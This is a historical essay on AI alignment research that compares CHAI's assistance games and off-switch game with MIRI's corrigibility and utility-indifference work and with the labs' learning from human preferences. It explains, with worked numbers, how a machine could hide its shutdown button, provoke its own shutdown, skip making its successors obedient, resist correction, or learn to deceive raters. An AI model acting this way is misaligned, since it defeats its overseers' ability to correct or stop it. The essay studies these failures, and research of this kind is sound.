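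Suppose Ines spends her evenings reading. Her robot could let her keep reading, get her hooked on a phone game, or encourage her to take up the violin. The numbers are the ratings she would give the resulting evenings.

| Robot's choice | By her present preferences | By the preferences she would come to have |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her reading | 5 | 5 |
| Get her hooked on the game | 1 | 10 |
| Encourage the violin | 1 | 10 |

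A robot that follows her later preferences has as much reason to push the game as the violin. A robot that follows her present preferences, or that acts only when her present and later selves would both approve, will push neither. No rule based on these numbers alone can favor the violin over the game, although most people would see an important difference between them.

Carroll and his co-authors compare eight natural definitions of alignment for settings where preferences can change. They find that each may either allow undesirable influence or make the machine too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing alignment techniques can systematically reward a machine for questionable influence in these settings. Russell had the same worry about click-maximizing algorithms, but here it applies even to a system meant to serve its users' preferences.

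One later response is to rely less on fixed instructions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* discusses the constitution that Anthropic published for its models in 2026, which contrasts predictable rules with judgment that can adapt to new situations. According to the paper, a constitution that favors judgment is, in principle, more robust when circumstances change. Good judgment might well distinguish the violin from the game. But designers would have to trust the machine's view of which changes are good for Ines, and the machine may have helped form her own view of them.

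### Many people and many machines

By 2020, some researchers at CHAI were considering several AI systems as well as several people. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider how 29 technical research directions might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They sort the directions by how many people delegate work and how many AI systems they delegate it to. Twelve involve one person and one system. The other 17, which include shared control over a system while it runs, involve several people, several systems or both.

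The report, known as ARCHES, questions whether it is enough to study one person delegating to one system. Two rival governments might each have a machine perfectly aligned with its goals, and still race to deploy more powerful systems before anyone had made them safe. ARCHES lists such races among the social conditions that could lead to catastrophe, along with economic displacement and people becoming too dependent on machines. It also argues that AI could threaten human survival without reaching human-level intelligence.

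Critch and Krueger do not rank the 29 directions or claim that extinction is likely, and they warn that each direction could do harm if people applied it carelessly. They still see a place for research on a single person and a single machine, since some of its methods may carry over to larger groups. But Fickinger and colleagues show that a method can easily fail when extended in this way, since an algorithm that learns well from one person who wants to be understood can be manipulated when there are two people.

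## How the method differed from MIRI's

Nearly two years before CHAI's off-switch game, researchers at MIRI and Oxford had formulated the same question mathematically. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what a machine would have to value to accept being switched off. They tested one promising answer, found that it failed, and said the problem was still wide open. The two groups' work on this problem shows how differently they did research.

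### Paying a machine to be indifferent

In the 2015 model, a machine acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N is their first attempt at stating what they want, and may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues wanted to combine these into one function that would lead the machine to do five things:

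1. Shut down when someone presses the button.
2. Leave people free to press it.
3. Never press it itself or cause anyone else to.
4. Build other machines only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise pursue U_N.

The simplest combination follows U_N unless someone presses the button, and then gives a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose the robot in Ines's apartment expects its housework to be worth 10, and there is a 20% chance she will press the button. The robot could hide the button, or misbehave until the chance rises to 90%. Either would take effort and lower the value of the housework to 9.

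| Payment for shutting down | Just do the housework | Hide the button | Provoke her to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.8 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 14 | 9 | 27.9 |

The robot hides the button if its reward for being switched off is 4, and provokes her into pressing it if the reward is 30. A reward of 10 prevents both, but only while the housework is worth 10. If the housework came to be worth 20, the robot would hide the button, because hiding it would bring 19 and leaving it alone would bring 18.

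The payment therefore has to change with the machine's prospects. Soares and colleagues used a variation on utility indifference, an idea that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had introduced with an AI whose guard keeps a finger on a detonator. If someone presses the button, the machine gets U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

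The first term pays the machine what it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second takes away what it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. The machine still shuts down when told to, because the correction is the same whatever it does after the press. An action's total value is then

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]

Until someone presses the button, the machine therefore plans as if it were certain that nobody will.

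This makes the AI careless about the machines it builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would lower the value of its work by 1. If it skips this step, a press will leave the machinery running, which U_S counts as a loss of 1,000. But the correction rises by 1,001, so the AI comes out 1 ahead even if someone presses the button. It will not give up any value, however small, to meet the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix because the correction is what makes the AI indifferent. Armstrong's own version avoids the problem, but an AI that uses it can still take bad gambles, as if it had false beliefs.

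The machine also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the machine on heads and 0 on tails, for an expected value of 5. If the machine builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays untouched only on heads. The plan is then worth 10 under the formula, although the arm has no effect on the coin. A machine that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

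Soares and colleagues also doubted that their requirements were precise enough. They could not say how much effort a machine should spend on keeping its successors obedient, since one that set no limit might waste vast resources on checking and rechecking. Even shutting down is hard to define for a machine halfway through constructing a building, because stopping all the equipment at once could endanger people nearby. The requirements have lasted better than the proposal, and Nayebi (2026) still uses them to define corrigibility.

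### Starting from the agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their off-switch game as similar in spirit to MIRI's work. But they began with a machine that is unsure what the human wants and calculated its incentives, rather than trying to add shutdown to an existing utility function.

| Requirement | Utility indifference | Off-switch game with a rational human |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when told | Yes | Yes, once it has chosen to wait |
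| Doesn't prevent a press | Not always | Yes, if it is unsure whether its plan is good |
| Doesn't cause a press | Not always | Yes, since waiting is at least as good as switching itself off |
| Builds only obedient machines | No | Not part of the model |
| Otherwise pursues its normal goal | Yes, as if nobody will press the button | It has no separate normal goal |

The game handles preventing and causing a press better, but its robot makes a single decision and can't build anything. The two groups also treated bad cases differently. MIRI's researchers began with the behavior they wanted and looked for a design that would produce it, so one bad case was enough for them to reject a design. CHAI's researchers worked out when a given design behaves well, and if they found a bad case, such as a person who makes too many mistakes, they added a condition to the theorem.

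Soares and colleagues had considered and rejected making the machine uncertain about its utility function. They imagine a machine that should maximize people's internal satisfaction but is uncertain what brings it about. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. But the machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to the programmers' mistaken assumption that satisfaction is what matters. Yudkowsky later developed this objection in his argument about fully updated deference.

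The off-switch game doesn't answer it, because the game begins after someone has built a robot with the right aim. Armstrong came closer to CHAI's position in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). He found that a machine that assigned probabilities to utility functions could learn values without manipulating the learning process, but added that nobody yet knew of general agents with the required features.

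### The foundations MIRI wanted

*Corrigibility* was one of six papers supporting the research agenda that MIRI published in December 2014. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain the agenda by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program that works backward through the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the ideal program to understand what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built a machine smarter than people.

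MIRI also studied how a machine should reason when it hasn't worked out everything its beliefs imply. A traditional test of rational probabilities is that nobody can offer you a set of bets that you are sure to lose. You can pass only if you know all the consequences of your beliefs, because a bettor who has done more of the mathematics can exploit whatever you have missed. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, weakens the test by considering only bets that someone can work out quickly. This gave MIRI a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

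In July 2016 MIRI added a second agenda closer to CHAI's interests. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced eight problems in machine learning and said they would take up about half of its research time. One example is a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat, much like the robot in Russell's story. MIRI proposed studying robots that notice the question is unclear and ask, and robots that assume, without asking, that doubtful things aren't food.

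MIRI meant this agenda for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and grows out of existing machine learning. In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now thought an early arrival more likely. Yet MIRI cut back the machine-learning work that year because, according to its *2017 in review* (2018), the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than the other agendas. Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, left MIRI in 2017.

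By its own estimate, MIRI had learned much more about ideal reasoning than about how to make a machine accept correction. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rates the institute's progress each year from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Work on logical uncertainty and on how a machine can model a world that contains it scored 5, 5 and 2 in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Error tolerance, the part of the agenda that included the shutdown problem, scored 1, 1 and 2.

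MIRI did not expect its theories to be directly useful to engineers. In a 2018 update, its director, Nate Soares, called the aim "deconfusion," which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. At age ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700, but later mathematicians developed clearer concepts that students can now simply learn. Soares considered "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system to be about as confused as infinity once was. He valued logical induction because it made one such subject a little clearer, and did not expect machine learning researchers to use it.

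### What an assistance game takes for granted

In 2018, MIRI grouped many of its open problems under the name embedded agency. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces them with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, made of the same material, and able to alter herself. The robot in an assistance game is like Alexei. A designer lists its actions, a transition function gives the result of each one, and the robot's reasoning happens outside the world it reasons about.

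Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that knows its own code can get even an easy choice wrong. Their example is a program that can take $5 or $10 and looks for a proof of what it would get from each choice. Suppose it proves that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. It will then take the $5, which makes the proved statement true, because in logic any claim about what follows from something that never happens counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the program can prove this too. By Löb's theorem (1955), the statement is therefore provable. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. The robot in an assistance game avoids this error only because its designer has told it what every action would lead to, including the ones it won't take.

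An assistance game also assumes that the true goal is on the robot's list of possible goals. If it isn't, Bayesian learning loses many of its guarantees. Demski and Garrabrant note that the learner can still predict almost as well as its best hypothesis, even while its probabilities oscillate forever and its estimates of hidden quantities are badly wrong. The human's goal is a hidden quantity in an assistance game, so a robot could predict a person's behavior well and still misjudge what that person wants.

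They make a related point by imagining an assistance game with a toddler. The toddler in CHAI's self-driving car example clearly needs to get to preschool, but this one may be too irrational to have any goal, or may have one that makes sense only within a mistaken picture of the world. A robot could make the child seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. People might seem much like this toddler to a machine far more intelligent than they are.

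The remaining assumption is that the robot can reason without limit. To learn from one of Ines's actions, it must work out how she would pursue each possible goal. Soares and Fallenstein compare this kind of problem to a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built and still be unable to tell which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this kind of uncertainty. CHAI's researchers used approximations when an exact calculation would take too long, and these often worked in tests. MIRI wanted a theory of what makes reasoning good when it can't be exact.

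MIRI made some of the same simplifications. The machine in the 2015 shutdown paper also has a fixed list of actions and exact probabilities, and its programmers already know how to define U_S. Soares and colleagues called this setup a toy model and expected the eventual theory to look nothing like it.

### Why each side kept to its method

MIRI mainly argued that a capable machine will find whatever a simplified model leaves out. Both the agenda and the shutdown paper cite a program that Bird and Layzell used in 2002 to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the program would never have found this in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A proof about a robot modeled as separate from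 its world could fail in the same way if a real robot found a way to alter its own reasoning or the person's answers. MIRI (2017) therefore argued that developers must be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their claim that a system is safe.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is much simpler than the real conflicts it represents. They leave out additional people, any drawback to disabling the switch and any doubt about the robot's plans, expecting the main result to hold without them. Such a model can settle whether a machine must resist shutdown unless someone programs it not to, even if many of the model's details are wrong. The model also uses mathematics that AI researchers already know, which mattered because the center's largest funder and its director both wanted mainstream researchers to take up the work.

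The work that followed supports CHAI's claim about participation. Wängberg and colleagues changed how the model represented the human's mistakes, Garber and colleagues changed what each player knows, and Carey, with MIRI funding, changed the robot's formula. Each could take the existing model, alter one assumption and calculate the result. But all three kept the robot separate from its world, as MIRI might have predicted. It is easy to question the assumptions that appear in a tractable model's equations, but much harder to notice assumptions like this separation, which made the equations possible.

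### People and ideas in common

The two groups worked in the same city and knew each other well. Russell was an advisor to MIRI, and in February 2017 MIRI's newsletter advertised summer internships at both organizations. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote MIRI's machine-learning agenda, later moved to CHAI, where he and Russell further developed his work on machines with several owners.

He also brought Löb's theorem, which researchers connected with MIRI had used in 2014 to study programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. The theorem shows that two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The statement that both cooperate is therefore true if it is provable, and the theorem then implies that it is provable.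 The two programs cooperate through the same circular reasoning that costs another program $5.

This result assumed that the programs could search through proofs of any length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that programs with finite time can also cooperate in this way if their limits are high enough. He began the work at MIRI and published it through CHAI in 2019. The proof removes the assumption of unlimited reasoning from one small problem, and it uses a kind of logic that hardly appears in CHAI's papers on assistance games.

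By 2018 MIRI was keeping most of its new results private, which made it harder for CHAI to build on them. But anyone could still work on the questions MIRI had already published, and in 2020 CHAI included embedded agency in its plans for future research.

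## How the method differed from the industry labs'

The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind agreed with CHAI that people can't write down everything they want from a machine. But CHAI began with a mathematical model of a person and a robot, while the labs began with the strongest learning systems they had and looked for practical ways to give them better goals.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out this approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), two months before CHAI opened. Their example is an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is faster, hide a mess instead of cleaning it, or throw out someone's phone because it can't keep asking what belongs to whom. It might also push a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting, or take habits from the office to a factory floor where they are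 dangerous. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation, and preferred problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They mentioned CIRL as one way to keep a robot from harming people's interests, but thought practical systems with a rich enough model of people were a long way off.

In 2017 DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments for testing agents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which an agent has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings in a way it can't reverse. CHAI's lava and vase worlds look much the same, but CHAI built them to show how its own methods behaved.

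### A backflip in under an hour

The labs' best-known safety result of these years came from researchers at both of them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and game-playing programs without letting them see a score. Three processes ran at once:

- An agent acted to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
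- A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie or skipped the pair.
- A neural network adjusted its reward estimate r̂ to fit the person's choices, and the agent went on training with the new estimate.

The network treats the person as Boltzmann-rational, with the two clips σ¹ and σ² as the options:

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(Σ r̂(σ¹)) / [exp(Σ r̂(σ¹)) + exp(Σ r̂(σ²))]

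Σ r̂(σ) is the predicted reward summed over the steps of the clip. The network is fitted by minimizing

loss(r̂) = −Σ [ μ(1) ln P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) ln P(σ² ≻ σ¹) ]

over all the comparisons so far. μ(1) is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie, and μ(2) is the remainder. Suppose the network predicts a total of 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second. It then gives the first a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second.

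With this formula alone, one careless answer about two very different clips could produce a very large loss and distort the estimate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the probability of every answer at 5% or more, which limits the loss from any one comparison to about 3.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to an agent trained on the true reward |
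| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning in most games, but often below an agent trained on the true score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The robot moves forward while standing on one leg |

Contractors gave most of the feedback. They had only a sentence or two describing each task and took three to five seconds per comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. An Atari game required about $36 of labor at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing. The backflip, which had no obvious reward function, took less than an hour of feedback.

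The evidence from real people was more limited than it appears in the table. Each result with human feedback on the robotics tasks and Atari games came from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for two robotics tasks and for the new behaviors. On the game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

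Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally kept repeating. The reward network had learned only part of the goal, and the agent had moved into situations that the early clips did not cover. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

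### One choice formula, two designs

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their work could be seen as an instance of CIRL in which the person can only state preferences. This description is mathematically valid, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes an assistance game.

| | Learning from comparisons | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | The reward, though the agent acts on a single estimate | The person's goal, and the robot plans with its probabilities for each possibility |
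| The person's role | Supplies answers about clips | A player who may act partly to inform the robot |
| Choice of questions | A separate procedure selects the clips | The robot can ask when an answer is worth the interruption |
| When learning stops | When the comparisons stop | When the robot has nothing left to learn |
| Scale by 2018 | Atari games from screen images, and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom | Exact solutions to a cooking game with up to six recipes |

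Christiano and colleagues estimated uncertainty about the reward, usually by training three reward networks on different samples of the comparisons. But the agent maximized the average of the networks' outputs, so it behaved as if it were certain of the reward. Disagreement between the networks affected only which clips the person saw next, and on some tasks choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random. The agent had no way to ask a question or wait for an answer.

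The formula also treats every answer as a plain statement of preference. In the driving game Enduro, contractors tended to favor clips in which the agent made any progress toward passing another car. This was closer to teaching than to judging the score, and it helped the agent outperform one trained on the score itself. An assistance game could represent the contractors' reason for answering this way, which the comparison method did not.

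Leaving out the second player and the planning over beliefs made the labs' method much easier to scale. Researchers could switch to a better reinforcement learning algorithm when one appeared, without changing how people gave feedback.

### Work that is hard to judge

Most people can pick the better-looking of two backflips, but few can tell which of two pages of machine code is safer. In 2018 the labs proposed several ways to help people make these harder judgments.

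In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) presented DeepMind's proposal, reward modeling, in which reward learning continues alongside the agent's training. In the recursive version, people first train simple agents and then use them to help evaluate more capable ones. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, a person might rely on assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. People would have trained each assistant the same way, on an easier task. The plan depends on evaluating the work being easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' small mistakes would grow from one stage to the next. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that people would need tools for looking inside the reward model and the agent, to prevent deception.

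The two proposals from OpenAI used language more directly. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones that a trained system can answer. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, the person might ask for the population, how many pineapples a Dane eats in a year and how long shops store them. The system then learns to imitate the whole process, so it can help with harder questions. In debate, two copies of a system argue and a human judge picks the winner, on the assumption that it is easier to defend the truth than a lie. A first experiment used images of handwritten digits and replaced the human judge with a simple program that could see only a few pixels. The debate made the program more accurate.

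Carroll, then a Berkeley student, compared amplification and debate with CIRL in his 2018 survey. He thought the two proposals needed weaker assumptions about people than CIRL does, because they rely on people reasoning carefully in a setting designed for it. CIRL needs a model of how the person behaves throughout the interaction. But Carroll also thought amplification and debate required machines to imitate people far better than they could at the time.

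The first of Leike and colleagues' two criticisms of CIRL was that it replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. This is true, but a reward network also needs something like a prior, because it has to estimate rewards in situations that nobody has compared. Leike and colleagues note that common networks extrapolate linearly, so the predicted reward can head toward infinity in extreme cases. A designer who uses such a network has made an assumption about unfamiliar situations, probably without meaning to.

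Leike and colleagues' second criticism was that nobody can prescribe how a user should behave, and that a user who knew her reward function could just give it to the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded the point about prescribing behavior, and a person can know a goal without being able to state it. But Leike and colleagues were right that people often don't know all their preferences, and CHAI's original game assumed that they do. A year after this criticism, Chan and colleagues dropped that assumption in their study of people who are still learning what they like.

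### From clips to sentences

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied learning from comparisons to text. They started with a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that had 774 million parameters. Paid labelers read four possible continuations of a text and chose the best. A reward model learned to predict these choices, using the same exponential formula with four options instead of two, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to maximize

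R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

Here x is the text so far, y is the continuation, r is the learned reward, ρ is the original language model and π is the adjusted one. β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model and is unrelated to the person's rationality. If the adjusted model is ten times as likely as the original to write a sentence and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23.

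Without Ziegler and colleagues' penalty, the model can drift toward incoherent text that the reward model rates highly because it was never trained on anything similar. Inverse reward design handles a similar problem by working out which rewards are still plausible. The penalty instead discourages unfamiliar behavior without accounting for uncertainty about the reward, which is much easier to compute for a large network.

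Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to adjust a model's style. Labelers preferred the adjusted model's text to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was physical description. The team collected 60,000 comparisons for summaries. Collecting them throughout training helped, as it had in Pong. On one of the two summarization tasks, labelers preferred the resulting model 71% of the time to one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's summaries.

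The summaries also showed how a reward model can learn from people's habits instead of their goals. The fine-tuned models mostly copied whole sentences and skipped irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred the results to human-written reference summaries, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, their errors were systematic, and the Boltzmann formula cannot separate a systematic error from a real preference. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that asking the same labelers to grade the finished model would not reveal the problem.

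OpenAI used a later version of this method to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022, and reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard part of building language models.

### Comparing rewards without training an agent

A learned reward function can produce good behavior and still be wrong. Suppose Ines rates coffee 2, tea 1 and no drink 0, but the robot has learned 2 for coffee, 0 for tea and 1 for no drink. The robot makes coffee under either set of ratings, so its behavior doesn't reveal the error until the coffee runs out and it brings her no drink instead of tea. A correct reward function can also look bad because the agent failed to learn from it.

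*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to compare reward functions directly. It was a joint project, with Gleave at both Berkeley and DeepMind, Dennis and Russell at Berkeley, Shane Legg at DeepMind, and Jan Leike at OpenAI after moving from DeepMind.

Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. Doubling every reward is one such difference. Another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. A designer might use it to give the robot points for approaching the kitchen and take them back when it leaves. EPIC first removes any shaping by computing

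C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Shaping changes these averages by exactly enough to cancel its effect on R(s, a, s′). EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

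D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If reward depends only on the drink that results, and all three outcomes count equally, Ines's rewards and the robot's have a correlation of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much reward an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong function, even in an environment where actions have different effects:

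loss ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. K grows when the agent's best policies often use transitions that the comparison rarely included. The guarantee is loose because the factor 16/(1 − γ) is already 1,600 when γ = 0.99.

Later work found weaknesses in EPIC. It draws states and actions independently, so it can test a learned reward on transitions that never occur. Gleave and colleagues wanted this because such transitions might become possible in another environment, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that learned rewards are inaccurate outside their training data. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance does not always guarantee a small loss relative to the largest possible. Researchers still use EPIC as a point of reference, as in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under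 Transition Sparsity* (2025).

EPIC is more useful for the labs' approach than for assistance games. It compares finished reward functions, which reward modeling produces, whereas a robot in an assistance game assigns probabilities to many possible reward functions. The Berkeley researchers who worked on EPIC were helping to solve a problem that the labs' method had created.

### What the labs took from Berkeley

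Today's chatbots seem to descend from work that did not need CHAI's theory of assistance games, although Christiano and colleagues called their method an instance of CIRL. They write that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and co-authors, who published in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and co-authors. The formula for preferences goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Ziegler and colleagues took the use of comparisons from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and the penalty from work by Jaques and co-authors.

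There is better evidence that CHAI influenced how the labs described their goals. Leike and colleagues directly credit CIRL with two insights that "also motivate our research direction." One is that building agents to optimize a reward they can't observe directly can help when people can't give feedback on everything the agents do. The other is that finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they want is a central problem. These insights concern the aims of the research more than the algorithms.

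In the 2020 progress report, Russell claims that many settings studied by other safety groups "can be understood within the assistance-game framework." Carroll made a similar argument in 2018. Both may be right even if the other groups took nothing from CHAI, because a sufficiently general framework can describe work developed independently of it.

Most moves between CHAI and the industry labs came too late to explain the early results. Christiano was at Berkeley in June 2016 and at OpenAI a year later, but being at the same university as CHAI's founders does not show that he got the method from them. The progress report lists four former students whom CHAI expected to make substantial contributions. One of them, Rohin Shah, accepted a job at DeepMind in 2020, after the 2017 and 2019 papers. The other three went to professorships: Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Jaime Fisac at Princeton after a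 year at the self-driving car company Waymo, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT after a planned year at Facebook. Dragan joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its AI safety and alignment work. These moves gave people trained in CHAI's ideas a chance to influence later work at the labs, but they do not show which methods those people changed.

Current practice still resembles the 2017 design more than an assistance game. It uses the same choice formula, and, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, the training signal stays fixed after the data are collected. A chatbot trained this way can still ask its user what she means. It learns to do so to the extent that people preferred such replies during training, and it does not have to calculate how useful her answer would be.

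Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) argue for assistance games as an alternative to training on human ratings, which they say can reward an assistant for deceiving the people who rate it. They argue that an assistant that shares its user's goal has less reason to deceive her. AssistanceZero gives the approach some support, but only for building houses in Minecraft. For chatbots, they propose having a language model play the user in training, but the assistant might then learn to suit that model's peculiarities instead of a person's.

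## Where the work was published and who read it

Unlike OpenAI and DeepMind, CHAI had no systems of its own on which to test and use new training methods, so its ideas would matter only if other researchers adopted them. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report 2020*, says the center wanted its new model to become the normal approach in AI instead of staying within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community." It therefore aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences. In computer science, conferences referee full papers and often count for more than journals.

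### Fifteen papers

The progress report groups CHAI's main results under numbered headings. Six of these headings cover assistance games and the research closest to them, and together they list 15 papers.

| Venue | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 4 | Defining the assistance game; inverse reward design; Overcooked; inferring what people believe about how the world works |
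| ICML (machine learning) | 2 | The faster solver; learning people's biases |
| IJCAI (AI in general) | 2 | The off switch; obedience |
| HRI (human–robot interaction) | 2 | People still learning what they like; similar options |
| UAI (uncertainty in AI) | 1 | People who may or may not be teaching |
| ISRR (robotics) | 1 | Teaching a robot a recipe |
| *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, a journal | 1 | Noticing that no goal fits |
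| A workshop on specifying goals | 1 | Asking designers about reward functions |
| Under review in September 2020 | 1 | One formula for many kinds of feedback |

Russell names six target conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, IJCAI, UAI, HRI and ICLR, another machine learning conference. Eleven of the 15 papers appeared at one of these, which is consistent with his stated targets. None of the 15 appeared at ICLR, but it did publish the paper on the unbroken vase, which has its own heading and is not counted among them. But Russell and his staff chose which papers to feature, left out the branches at Michigan and Cornell, and gave no figures for rejected submissions.

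The progress report also has an appendix of publications, which takes up about a third of its pages. Counting these publications would be misleading, because the appendix lists work by the center's professors on any subject. It includes papers on choosing a leader in a computer network and on manipulating financial benchmarks, and a patent application for software that predicts and alters the impression a face makes.

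### What the conferences rewarded

HRI named the study of similar options its best technical paper of 2020, and the paper on teaching a robot a recipe took second place in a competition for speculative ideas at ISRR. These prizes came from the wider robotics community, one of the audiences CHAI wanted to reach. They are evidence that the research on people and robots was good, but not that the methods would keep a very capable machine under control.

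Peer review can also make a result more rigorous. Critch's theorem about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code began as a conjecture at MIRI, and according to Russell, it was hard to formalize well enough for referees to accept. Critch posted a version in 2016, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the theorem in 2019. Logicians could then rely on it, but people who think advanced AI may arrive soon would consider three years a long delay.

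Papers on subjects further from a single robot doing a measurable task tended to appear elsewhere. NeurIPS did accept one paper on machines with several owners, but an earlier paper on the same subject went to a smaller conference on AI, ethics and society, as did the papers on incomplete contracts and silly rules. ARCHES, which set out 29 research directions, was still a preprint, a paper posted online without waiting for peer review.

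A typical conference paper has about eight pages for its main argument. This is enough for a model, a theorem and a small experiment, and many of CHAI's papers contain just that, but it leaves little room to explain why a result about a one-round game should hold for machines far more capable than people. Russell needed a book to make that argument, and its readers had to judge it without the help of referees. Conference deadlines also favor tasks that researchers can build and score within months, such as crossing a grid with lava in it. This was sometimes an advantage because other researchers could easily reuse the tasks, as many did with the five Overcooked kitchens.

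CHAI says it was open about its motive. Russell lists "legitimacy building" among the center's goals, meaning that its researchers discuss reducing catastrophic risk in papers and talks so that others find it easier to do the same. But a paper that states this motive can still be useful to someone who ignores it. A roboticist, for example, can correct for similar paths without thinking about losing control of AI. This helped the work spread, but it also makes a citation weak evidence that the reader accepted Russell's larger argument. Hiring is better evidence of acceptance. As far as CHAI knew in 2020, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired to its faculty after a job talk about misaligned machines and the new model.

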